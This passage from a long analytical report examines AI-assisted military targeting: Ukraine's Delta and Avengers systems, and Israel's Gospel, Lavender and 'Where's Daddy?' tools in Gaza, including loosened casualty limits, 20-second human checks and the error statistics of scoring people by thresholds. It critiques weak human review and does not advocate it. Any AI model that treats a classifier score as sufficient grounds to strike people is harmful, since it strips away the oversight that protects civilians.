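The data goes out of date, however. CSIS notes that recognition software needs constant updates as the enemy changes its camouflage, and Zvook's developers need about a week of recordings to teach it the sound of a new drone. Even Ukraine still has data shortages. Technicians told Sylvia that the automatic mode of Sky Sentinel, a gun turret for shooting down drones, was largely ineffective because they lacked good enough data to train it. Crews aim it by remote control instead.

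### Russia's counterpart

There is less evidence about Russian software, and much of it comes from Ukrainians. New America reports that in 2023 Russian commanders around Bakhmut used an app called Alpine Quest to locate Ukrainian equipment, plan routes of attack and coordinate with neighbouring units. Russian troops also spread smartphones across the field to record gunfire and calculate where it came from. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that by August 2026 Russia was developing an equivalent to Delta, though she thought Ukraine still had an edge. Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian air defence commander has also voiced concern about Russia's growing use of AI to plan missile and drone attacks on cities.

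Russian officers have also shortened the cycle in simpler ways, without AI. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* cites a Russian military journal on an officer who bypassed the artillery commander and sent his requests straight to the batteries. It also describes improvised mortar teams that could fire without further clearance. Both practices removed someone who might have refused permission to fire.

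### What is left of the check

Ukrainian officials maintain that people make the decisions and the software saves them work. Much of the evidence supports them. A commander who once heard a set of coordinates and the word "howitzer" over the radio can now open an image, read the object's history and message the crew that found it. Most of the time saved was previously spent relaying information and waiting, rather than thinking. When the target is a gun in a field, the person who orders the strike may well have better evidence than in 2022.

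But fewer people may examine the target. Each handoff in the traditional chain gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake, though Andreasen is right that it also added delay and could lose context. With Delta, one person's label can bring drones from several units while analysts who might correct it are still working. A commander who has approved attacks in advance has approved a type of target in an area, not the individual target, so he relies on whoever clicks "howitzer" to be right.

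The order of events has also changed. With Avengers, the software finds a target first and a human then confirms it. A Ukrainian drone pilot quoted in War Room, who goes by "Kasper", thinks AI can help with targeting, but only after a human identifies the threat.

That matters most when the target is a person. Almost 240,000 of the 820,000 strike reports in the ministry's count, or 29 percent, concern enemy personnel. Avengers mainly looks for vehicles and equipment, and telling one side's infantry from the other's on drone video is hard enough that the display has a colour for doubtful cases. Identifying civilians is harder still. Méheut and Konovalova describe a belt miles wide in which drones can, within seconds, spot and hit anything that moves. If a car drives into it, it is up to the soldier who labels the car and the pilot who sees it last to apply the legal presumption that the driver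 is a civilian.

The points programme rewards confirmed hits, which should discourage crews from attacking wrecks, but crews earn nothing for rightly leaving a target alone. Domestic regulation doesn't set a minimum check either. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, the government refused to regulate military AI because it wanted developers to be able to respond quickly to the front. Bondar told GZERO Media that Ukraine keeps people in the loop more for safety than for ethics, because the software still makes too many mistakes. That is a sound reason for human review, but it weakens as the software improves.

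Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that AI makes it possible to automate parts of the kill chain. In June 2026 he told Reuters that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow combat decisions down. Yossi Sariel had made the same complaint about Israeli analysts five years earlier.

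## Gaza, October 2023 to early 2024: from case-by-case checks to seconds per target

Two days into the Gaza war, Herzi Halevi, then Israel's chief of staff, told a cabinet meeting that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. When Halevi explained that the army had not approved that many targets, Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. The newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth later published the exchange, which Ben Daniel (2026) cites in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*.

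This account of a closed meeting is second-hand, but other evidence supports Halevi's answer. Kingsley and several colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Eleven officers and officials said the air force had gone through much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days.

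### The pace of the bombing

The Israeli air force said it dropped 6,000 bombs on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign. Elliott calculates this as 36 targets an hour in *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 article on the law blog Opinio Juris. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army's count of targets had reached 15,000, more than twice its total for the 2014 war. By mid-December, according to Brumfiel, the count had passed 22,000, including more than 3,500 since a week-long truce ended on 1 December.

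The daily pace of bombing fell from about 860 targets in those first days to about 370 over the following month and roughly 250 in December. It was fastest at the start, when the air force still had targets that analysts had prepared before the war. New targets kept it from slowing much further.

Some of the new targets came from the Gospel, the system that proposes buildings. The army told reporters that the Gospel helped it choose many targets in real time and found fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. In November 2023, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that investigates with the Hebrew site Local Call, reported a different account from its sources. They said that systems like the Gospel allowed the army to strike, on a massive scale, homes where a single Hamas member lived, even a junior one, and a former intelligence officer called the result a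 "mass assassination factory".

According to both accounts, software sped up the work, and the army acknowledged that month that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. But it's not known how many of the 22,000 targets the Gospel proposed, or how long anyone spent checking its proposals. The well-known figure of 20 seconds per target is for Lavender, which was used to target people.

The officers who supplied targets were under heavy pressure. Five told Kingsley that many had been encouraged to propose a certain number each day. A few elite units had time to look for senior commanders, but most intelligence units, especially those attached to infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to build a much longer list of low-ranking fighters. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. remembered superiors shouting at his team for more targets.

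### The order of 7 October

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas inside Israel, the military leadership issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to strike fighters of any rank, as well as lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. In earlier Gaza wars, the military had concentrated on senior commanders, weapons depots and rocket launchers. Under the order, officers could endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, and needed a senior commander's permission only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic.

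The Israeli military already had four levels of permitted risk to civilians: none, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. Officers had rarely gone as high as 10 before the war, but 20 was now the standard. The US had been much stricter in its campaign against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. According to +972 Magazine, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. He said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

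Kingsley describes two attacks on the same man, Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the military telephoned two neighbours before hitting his house with a small warning projectile, and everyone, including al-Najjar, got out. The order of 7 October 2023 made such warning shots optional, and officers rarely used them. On 10 October a jet bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. His brother, who saw the aftermath, said the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

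Kingsley and Abraham between them give enough dates to set out the changes in order.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may attack fighters of any rank and endanger up to 20 civilians per strike |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | The high command removes the daily limit |
| About 21 October | The army lets officers act on Lavender's lists of junior fighters without examining the evidence |
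| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when attacking low-ranking fighters who pose no imminent threat to troops |
| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10 civilians, unless the target is a top Hamas commander |

Military officials told the Times that the limit of 500 was a precaution meant to cap the number of daily strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, thought mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill.

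The officers Abraham interviewed remember the limits per strike somewhat differently. One said the limit was 20 civilians for each junior fighter, and another said 15. B. recalled that it was 15 in the first week, when "you didn't really count people", then fell to five, which made attacks very difficult, and later rose again. Kingsley's sequence is better evidence for the army as a whole, because the Times checked the orders with officers who knew their contents. B. may be describing what his own operations room did.

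The numbers were far higher for strikes on the most senior commanders. Four officers told Kingsley that the military occasionally permitted strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians, if senior generals or sometimes political leaders approved. One of Abraham's sources said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October. A paramedic counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, before rescuers had searched all the rubble.

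In an April 2024 statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army said that officers must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each target individually, not "categorically". It also said that its policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed during the war. Eight months later it acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, while insisting that its methods remained lawful. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

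These positions can be consistent. An army can keep the same legal definition of a fighter and still permit attacks on many more fighters and accept more harm to the people around them. But a standard limit on civilian deaths weakens individual assessment even if the procedure still requires it. Proportionality depends on the military value of killing a particular person, and killing 20 civilians might be excessive when the target is a foot soldier even if it would not be when the target is the head of a rocket unit. Abraham's sources said the limit applied to all suspected junior fighters whatever their importance, and that it saved time.

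### Rules or software?

People could have given all of these orders without a computer. They decided that junior fighters were worth bombing at home, and that killing 20 civilians in the process was acceptable. If the army had kept its old limits, a list of 37,000 names would have been of little use for attacking men in their family homes, because most of the strikes would have broken the rules.

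The software made the wider policy practical. In The New Yorker's *Inside Israel's Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), Abraham says that before such an attack, officers had to establish that the person belonged to an armed group, where his house was, how he communicated, and when he was at home. Officers could do that by hand for a short list of senior commanders, but not for tens of thousands of people. Abraham agreed with his interviewer that people at a higher level had made the decision and that AI was the only practical way to carry it out.

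According to a Washington Post investigation quoted on Slashdot, some people familiar with Israeli practice argue instead that automation enabled the army to accept more civilian deaths, because it made large numbers of targets easy to generate. The army told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

The dates support Abraham's explanation, at least for Lavender. Generals ordered attacks on low-ranking fighters within hours of the Hamas assault, two weeks before the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists. But they already had a targets directorate and years of experience with such tools, so they may have widened the policy partly because they expected software to supply the names.

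### How Lavender won approval

According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Israel's intelligence in Gaza drew on near-constant aerial surveillance and decades of records on Palestinians, and was as close to perfect as modern combat allows. But B. told Abraham that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives and did not know who they were.

Abraham's April 2024 investigation relies on six intelligence officers who all joined up after 7 October and had hands-on experience with these systems. Only one was particularly senior, and most talked partly because they objected to what the army had asked them to do. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be fighters, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior members of Hamas.

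At first, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. On that basis, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, around 21 October. Abraham gives no exact date or sample size and does not name who made the decision.

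Before the approval, an officer cross-checked the evidence against each man. Afterwards, if Lavender had marked someone as a junior fighter, officers did not have to ask why or look at the raw intelligence, and sources said officers treated the result much like an order. The several hundred checks in the sample replaced thousands of individual checks. The sample gave the army a rough idea of how many names were wrong, but not which ones, and a strike on the wrong person cannot be undone.

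Some of the officers defended the change. One argued that checking every junior suspect was a poor use of wartime staff, and that the army had to accept some mistakes and civilian deaths. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious because fear and anger do distort judgement, but the alternative to an angry soldier's hunch was a file of evidence, which anyone could have examined.

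### The 20-second check

The one remaining check was whether the person was male. Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Officers could confirm the person's sex by listening to a voice. B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human" apart from his stamp of approval.

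Those 20 seconds covered one step. Someone still had to consider how many civilians the strike would kill before the air force could bomb the man. B. was quick mainly because the protocol required so little of him, not necessarily because he was rushing. Four dozen checks of 20 seconds take 16 minutes, a small part of a working day.

More time for each check would not have helped much, because a voice on a recording cannot show whether a man is a fighter. According to B., many of Lavender's mistakes came from Hamas members giving their phones to a son or brother. These men would pass the check, which could catch only a mistake that put a woman on the list.

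Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, but there is wider evidence of the practice he described. Three officers told Kingsley that some units counted a man as a confirmed militant if he simply appeared in Lavender. Officers in other units were more careful. Software flagged phones near their owners' home addresses and recorded the calls, which Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to. Some officers would confirm a man only if they heard him talk about his own role in Hamas's military wing. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied by unit.

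Even some careful units relied on speech-to-text programs to translate conversations. According to the NZ Herald, an internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language systems failed to interpret key slang words. A reviewer who reads a faulty translation may misjudge the speaker even after taking as long as one who hears the call.

Abraham told The New Yorker that checking only whether a target was male was the protocol in "certain areas" of the military, and that some low-ranking officers found it so outrageous that they checked more than their orders required. Quoting 20 seconds as the Israeli standard leaves out these differences. His account also suggests that officers had time for better checks when they insisted on them.

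The army rejects this account. It told Abraham that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It told the Times that relying on Lavender alone was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. According to the army, AI was only ever the starting point of a process led by people.

### "Where's Daddy?" and the bombing of homes

Once officers had a name, they needed a place to strike, and Israeli surveillance could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house. Officers entered the names of men marked as targets into programs that tracked thousands of people at once, including one they called "Where's Daddy?". When a man seemed to have come home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. The air force might come hours later. B. described aircraft arriving at 5 a.m. to bomb all the houses his team had marked.

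The army attacked many men at home, when their families were most likely to be with them. Another officer, A., said this was the first option because finding someone at home was much easier than finding him in action. He gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and 10 civilians, usually women and children. Such a strike would kill mostly women and children, even if Lavender was right about the man.

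In the first two weeks, officers put several thousand people into the tracking programs, including members of Hamas's Nukhba special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said that a few weeks later, when ground troops moved into Gaza, officers added everyone Lavender had marked. Officers surprisingly low in the hierarchy had the authority to add people. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people in a day on his own initiative, because the number of attacks was falling.

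UN figures are consistent with a campaign against homes. In the first month, 6,120 of the dead, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. The London-based monitor Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Kingsley writes that this is almost five times its count for any comparable period elsewhere in its decade of records. These numbers don't show how the army chose each house. Some families were living near a tunnel or a senior commander, and no one has published a list of the houses that Lavender or "Where's Daddy?" led to.

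The army said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It blames Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians. Abraham's six sources partly agreed, describing tunnels under hospitals and schools and fighters moving around in ambulances. But several said there was no military activity in the homes where the army struck suspects.

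Three officers told Abraham that the air force used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save expensive ones, and so would not strike one who lived in a high-rise. The army replied that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that aircraft systems calculate where to release the rest. Both accounts could be true if the unguided bombs were used mostly on low-ranking targets.

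### Estimating who was inside

The limits on civilian deaths protected only people the army knew were there. In the most careful checks, officers hacked a suspect's phone to hear who was with him, or tried to trace the phones of everyone who had lived in the building before the war. This could take more than an hour, and early in the war officers often lacked time to do it for junior suspects.

Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley about a quicker way to estimate how many people were in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone and Wi-Fi activity to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 16 people used to live in a house and nine in ten residents had left the sector, the model would estimate that one or two people were inside.

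The Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City had 16 residents before the war, but dozens of relatives later moved in. On 16 November 2023, 52 people were there when the military struck the house in what it said was an attempt to destroy a Hamas tunnel. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Most people had left the neighbourhood, and phone reception across Gaza had failed several hours earlier. Kingsley reckons that the model would have predicted only a handful of civilians, well within the limit, although the house held more than twice the highest standard limit.

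The estimates could also be out of date. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad. A person had approved the attack, but nobody had checked the man's location for seven hours before the bomb hit. He had left, and it killed two women.

Starting in November, senior American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians, but this had little or no effect for at least several weeks. Eleven officers said that the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead afterwards, so it had little way of knowing how wrong the estimates were. In its statement to the Times, the army did not address questions about the model.

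### How long it lasted

E., one of the officers Abraham interviewed, said that the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the investigation, because the army approved Lavender's wide use only after about two weeks, and another officer said the biggest additions to the tracking lists came even later. E. may have been describing only his own unit.

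Abraham has given different accounts of how long the practice lasted. In April 2024 he told The New Yorker that it was most common in the first two months. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he said that checking that the target was male was the only supervision of Lavender's choices for "many, many months".

Two months is the safer estimate for the peak. Kingsley found that Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined, and that it began to tighten its casualty limits on 5 November. Weaker checks could easily have continued after the peak, on fewer and fewer targets.

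By April 2024, sources said, the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes. They said this was partly because of American pressure and partly because bombing had destroyed or damaged most homes and displaced almost everyone, which made software that matched people to houses much less useful. The orders of November and January concerned the number of civilians at risk, and neither source describes an order restoring the earlier check on whether a man was a fighter.

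### Reconciling the accounts

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argues that the army mostly describes what its tools are designed to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what they did with those tools. On his reading, software built to help analysts became a way to validate targets once the war began. He notes that the army's statement to the Guardian did not explicitly deny the 20-second review.

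That fits most of the evidence, including the army's statement that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Sixteen soldiers and officials also told Kingsley it was one of several databases that held suspects' phone numbers and addresses. But a database can contain scores, and some of its users can treat an entry as proof. The tool's existence is not really in dispute, since on 7 April 2024 an army spokesman defended its use in collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

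The army also said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. This is harder to reconcile with the public record, because in 2023 Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 had described a tool that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and applied a threshold. The army might mean that only an analyst's decision counts as an identification, in which case its denial is about the procedure rather than the software.

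The army's best argument is that junior intelligence officers see only part of the process. Tal Mimran, the former government adviser, and his co-author Gal Dahan say that the software's suggestions are a very preliminary step, and that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then examine them in a "target room" and sometimes send them back. In September 2026 the army made the same case against a documentary that Abraham and Szor had just announced in *‘NAZA’* (2026). A military official said in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the film's witnesses had served only in the first.

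Later stages of review help only if the reviewers know whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system. A former senior military official told reporters that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate this, the NZ Herald reports. It is unclear whether target files had the same gap. If they did, a superior would have struggled to overrule an analyst who relied only on Lavender, because he would not have known that the analyst had done so.

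Elliott doubts that the lawyers could have kept up. Mimran put their number at 50 at most, and Elliott estimates that perhaps 10 were on duty at a time. With 10 lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour, each would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is far more than 20 seconds but still short for judging an unfamiliar file.

Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments under Elliott's article. He had reviewed thousands of such files and had several times prevented a mistake that would have killed civilians. But he said that armies do not need a lawyer to review every file, and that this becomes impossible in large-scale combat. He also criticised Elliott for accepting anonymous testimony too readily. Cox is right that the calculation about lawyers proves little, especially because many of the first targets came from a list that analysts had vetted before the war. His warning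 about anonymous sources is less persuasive now, because the Times investigation, published eight months later, drew on many more people and dozens of military records.

Elliott and Cox also disagree about Fire Factory, which Mimran and Dahan describe as a program that combines developing a target with analyzing which weapons could hit it. Elliott thinks the intelligence staff who identify targets should be clearly distinct from the operations staff who strike them, so that the people who want to drop a bomb don't also choose whom to drop it on. Cox answers that the two groups work side by side in any competent military, and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. Neither had evidence of how officers used Fire Factory in October 2023.

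B. said his side "took out thousands of people" through automated systems, but there is no public record of how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, how many of those were civilians, or which units used the male-only check. Abraham told The New Yorker that he felt he had uncovered about a tenth of the information on how the military used these systems and who had authorised the protocols.

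## How people in Gaza were scored, and what a 10 percent error rate means

The Israeli army has not published how Lavender scores people. Between 2024 and 2026, outside analysts inferred a likely method from a public talk, Yossi Sariel's book and officers' testimony.

### Learning from known members

In February 2023, eight months before the war, Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 gave a talk on a tool that ranks people. He described it as a tool "for finding new terrorists". It relies on a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch later analysed his presentation.

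Most classification software learns from two sets of examples, such as pictures labelled "tank" and pictures labelled "not a tank". An army looking for members of a secretive group has only one set, the members it already knows about. It leaves everyone else unlabelled, so the unlabelled group includes both civilians and undiscovered members. The software finds which characteristics are more common among the known members than in the rest of the population, then scores each unlabelled person by how closely they resemble the known members.

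The technique can be trained without examples of confirmed civilians, so it would have suited an army that had kept no record of the candidates its analysts rejected. But a high score can't show whether an unlabelled man is a newly discovered member or a mistake.

In June 2026, computer scientist Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock of the Asser Institute published *Automating civilian harm*, a paper on Lavender. In an interview about it, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak lists the data that Israel holds on Gaza, including phone locations, messages, payments, video and family relationships. Sariel's book suggests that software could use such data to treat someone as more suspicious for sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or for repeatedly changing phones or addresses. None of this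 is illegal, and people with no link to an armed group do it too.

In the simplest textbook version, the software first estimates how likely a person with certain characteristics is to be on the list of known members. It then divides that probability by the share of all members who are on the list, which gives the probability that the person is a member. If 15 percent of the people with a certain pattern of calls and movements are on the list, and the army knows a quarter of all members, then 60 percent of the people with that pattern are members (0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6). But the army has to estimate how many members it doesn't know. If it assumes that it knows a quarter of all members but knows half, the correct figure for people with that pattern is 30 percent (0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3).

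This calculation also assumes that the known members are typical of the rest. That is doubtful for Gaza, because the officer B. said Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war. Software trained mostly on commanders might be good at finding other commanders but much worse at telling a junior gunman from a civilian neighbour. Unit 8200 may have corrected for this, but there is no public evidence either way.

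### How sure is the link to Lavender?

Human Rights Watch believes that the tool described in the talk is either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The tool in the talk and Lavender both came from Unit 8200, were trained on data about known members, and produced a score with an adjustable threshold.

Other analysts differ in how far they trust the connection. Rehak and Woodcock describe positive-unlabelled learning as Lavender's method without qualification. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, says it is not known exactly what data Lavender uses. Because the colonel spoke in the talk of locating dangerous people from a list fed into the system, Andersin suggests that the army may have been using facial recognition as an input. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses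 the reports about Lavender as an illustration without assuming that they are true.

The link is likely but unconfirmed. Most of the reasoning below applies to any system that scores people and sets a cutoff, whichever algorithm produces the scores.

Even if the software was the same, the army used it for a harder job in 2023. The colonel said that in 2021 it had picked out leaders of Hamas rocket units "from a large pool of known militants", Ynetnews reported. A mistake there might confuse a junior militant with a senior one. Lavender reportedly scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, nearly all of whom were civilians, so even a small rate of false matches would put many civilians on the list. For a list of 37,000 people to be 90 percent correct, Lavender could wrongly flag only about one resident in 600, counting children. If it made the same correct matches but wrongly flagged one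 resident in 100, the list would grow to about 56,000 people and be only 59 percent correct.

### 3,700 people

The officers said that Lavender marked 37,000 people, that 90 percent of them were marked correctly, and that each check took 20 seconds. The army disputes these figures. If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly linked 3,700 people to an armed group. The number of people the army attacked may be very different.

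The last column shows the officers' time, assuming that 100 officers share the work and each spends ten hours a day on it.

| Time per person | Total for 37,000 people | Time for 100 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 6 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 37 days |

Carefully checking each person for an hour would have been a lot of work, but possible, since the most intense bombing lasted about seven weeks. The army could also have started with the people it most wanted to attack and checked the others later. If these checks had caught half the mistakes, officers would have removed 1,850 people from the list, or one for every 20 hours of work.

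The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilians a check would spare against the military disadvantage, such as delay or a fighter who escapes. The more errors a list contains, the stronger the case for checking it. A check that halves the errors spares one in ten people on a list with a 20 percent error rate, but only one in 200 on a list with a 1 percent error rate. An army therefore has to know its error rate before it can decide which checks it may skip, and Wolf lists measuring that rate as the first possible precaution. According to the officers, the Israeli army did measure its error rate, but then used the result to justify checking less.

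### Why checking for men caught so little

The only check left for junior suspects was whether the person was male. It could remove a woman from the list, but not a civilian man.

The software probably misidentified few women as members. If the known members were all men, any software that took sex into account would have learned to give women very low scores. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who matches nine suspicious characteristics has a 90 percent chance of being a member, but only a 0.1 percent chance if that person is a woman. The officer checking a target's sex would then be repeating a test that the software had already applied.

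Suppose one in 20 of the 3,700 wrongly flagged people was a woman. A perfect check of each person's sex would remove all 185 women but leave 3,515 wrongly flagged men, raising the list's precision from 90 percent to about 90.5 percent. Even if the software had ignored sex and wrongly flagged as many women as men, the check would leave 1,850 civilian men on the list.

Wolf writes that a reviewer can find mistakes by checking whether some of the data behind the score makes sense, or by testing for something the software has not considered. Officers who only listened for a man's voice were not doing the first, and may not have been doing the second. They could have caught more mistakes by checking what the man did for a living, or whether he still used the phone that had made him a suspect.

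### What the accuracy sample could show

The 90 percent figure came from random sampling, which is a sound way to estimate an error rate. If the sample contained 300 people, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points either way. On a list of 37,000, that means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly flagged. A sample ten times as large would have narrowed the margin to about one point.

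A larger sample would not remove the bigger uncertainties. The staff who checked the sample compared Lavender's results with their own judgement of who had a link to Hamas. If Israeli intelligence wrongly believed that a man was a member, and Lavender marked him as one, the staff would count the result as correct. It is also not known whether they saw Lavender's score before judging each file. If they did, they may have been inclined to accept it.

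A link to Hamas is also a looser standard than the legal one. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a clerk could have a link to it without being a fighter. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and warns that civilians would be more likely to be targeted if the training data used similarly broad definitions. Testing the software against the same data would not reveal the error, because its output would match the labels it was trained on.

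The sample also reflected conditions in Gaza at only one moment. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave the north, and many of those who fled soon had new addresses and borrowed phones. If Lavender treated such changes as suspicious, as Sariel's book suggests it might, displacement was making civilians look more like militants. The army would have needed to keep sampling to find out whether this was happening.

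### Moving the threshold

The sample's result also applied only to the threshold that the army tested. In this invented example, officers lower the threshold in two steps.

| Lowest score on the list | People on the list | Real members | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| 70 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |

Lowering the cutoff score from 80 to 70 doubles the list, but the number of real members rises by only two-thirds while the number of mistakes rises fivefold. Of the 2,000 people added, 800 are not members. An officer who still thought of the system as "90 percent accurate" would be applying the old list's accuracy to the new names, only 60 percent of whom are members.

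A high threshold finds members who closely resemble the ones the army already knows. Lowering it adds members who resemble them less, along with a growing number of civilians who share some of their habits. But raising the threshold means missing more members. Wolf imagines a system in which 99 percent of the people who match every characteristic are members, but only half of all members match every one. An army that attacked only perfect matches would make very few mistakes, but it would miss half of the members.

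When setting the score threshold for the target list, a commander has to choose between including more civilians and leaving off more fighters. The software can't make that choice. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers are responsible for setting the threshold. Lowering it is also a convenient way to satisfy superiors who demand more targets, because it requires no new intelligence or change in the official procedure.

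### When the phone is in someone else's hands

Before a strike, the army has to locate a person as well as classify him correctly. Wolf notes that a soldier who sees a man in enemy uniform can do both at once. With a system like Lavender, the army classifies someone from records and later has to find him and make sure he is the right person.

Errors in these tasks compound. Suppose each of three things is true 90 percent of the time: the name is right, the man still has the phone that the army associates with him, and the phone is in the house. If the errors are independent, all three are true only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). More than a quarter of the strikes would then hit a house where the army had the wrong man or where its man was absent. Only the first rate comes from testimony, but the example shows why Lavender's precision cannot be treated as the precision of the strikes.

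The errors may not be independent, either. If a Hamas member gives his phone to his brother, the phone's old records can still produce a high score, its signal leads to the brother's house, and the voice on it is a man's. These three pieces of evidence seem to support each other, but they all come from the same phone.

Phones were an unreliable way to identify or track people in Gaza for other reasons too. The telecommunications ministry counted 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, fewer than one for every two residents, so relatives may well have shared some of them. Human Rights Watch says people in a war zone often change numbers and devices suddenly. The organization could confirm that Israel used a tool with the function of "Where's Daddy?", but not exactly how the tool worked.

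One common way to locate a phone is from the masts it can connect to, but this gives only an area, which in a crowded city may contain many homes. GPS is more precise, but Human Rights Watch considers neither method good enough by itself for an attack on a particular person. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and blocked fuel, and bombing had damaged the phone network, so many people could not charge their phones or get a signal. This would also have lowered the army's phone-based estimate of how many civilians remained. The operational data that Human Rights Watch found online contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, which would have been a weak basis for correcting the estimate.

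### Is the method itself unlawful?

Rehak and Woodcock argue that software like Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law. They say Lavender is used early in the strike cycle, and its targets then go to other systems that coordinate and schedule attacks by aircraft, artillery, drones or ground troops. *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), the German version of their interview, reports that they want such systems shut down immediately.

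It is fair to call this harm "pre-programmed." An army that picks a threshold with 90 percent precision and attacks everyone above it has accepted in advance that one target in ten will be a mistake, even when the system works as designed.

Wolf would probably not go as far. Armies already rely on indirect signs of who is a fighter. Even a uniform is an indirect sign, because soldiers are lawful targets for belonging to the enemy's forces, not for what they wear. He also thinks weak signs can become reliable when combined. In his view, an extremely high error rate could make attacks indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if reviewers do not correct it. At lower rates, the army must take whatever further precautions are feasible. Unlike a phone record, though, a uniform is meant to show other people that the wearer is a soldier.

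Human Rights Watch considers positive-unlabelled learning inadequate for identifying lawful targets, partly because nobody can properly examine the criteria the algorithm develops. It concludes that if Israeli forces acted on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny, as officers say they did, and harmed civilians as a result, the forces broke the laws of war and may have committed war crimes.

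The main disagreement is whether human review could ever correct such a list well enough. An immediate shutdown makes sense if it could not, or if armies under pressure will always stop trying. The testimony about Lavender supports the worry that armies will stop trying more than the worry that review cannot work, because the officers say the army gave up careful review but do not show that it was impossible. Their testimony makes a strong legal case against treating a score as sufficient grounds for a strike, but a weaker one against letting an analyst see a score at all.

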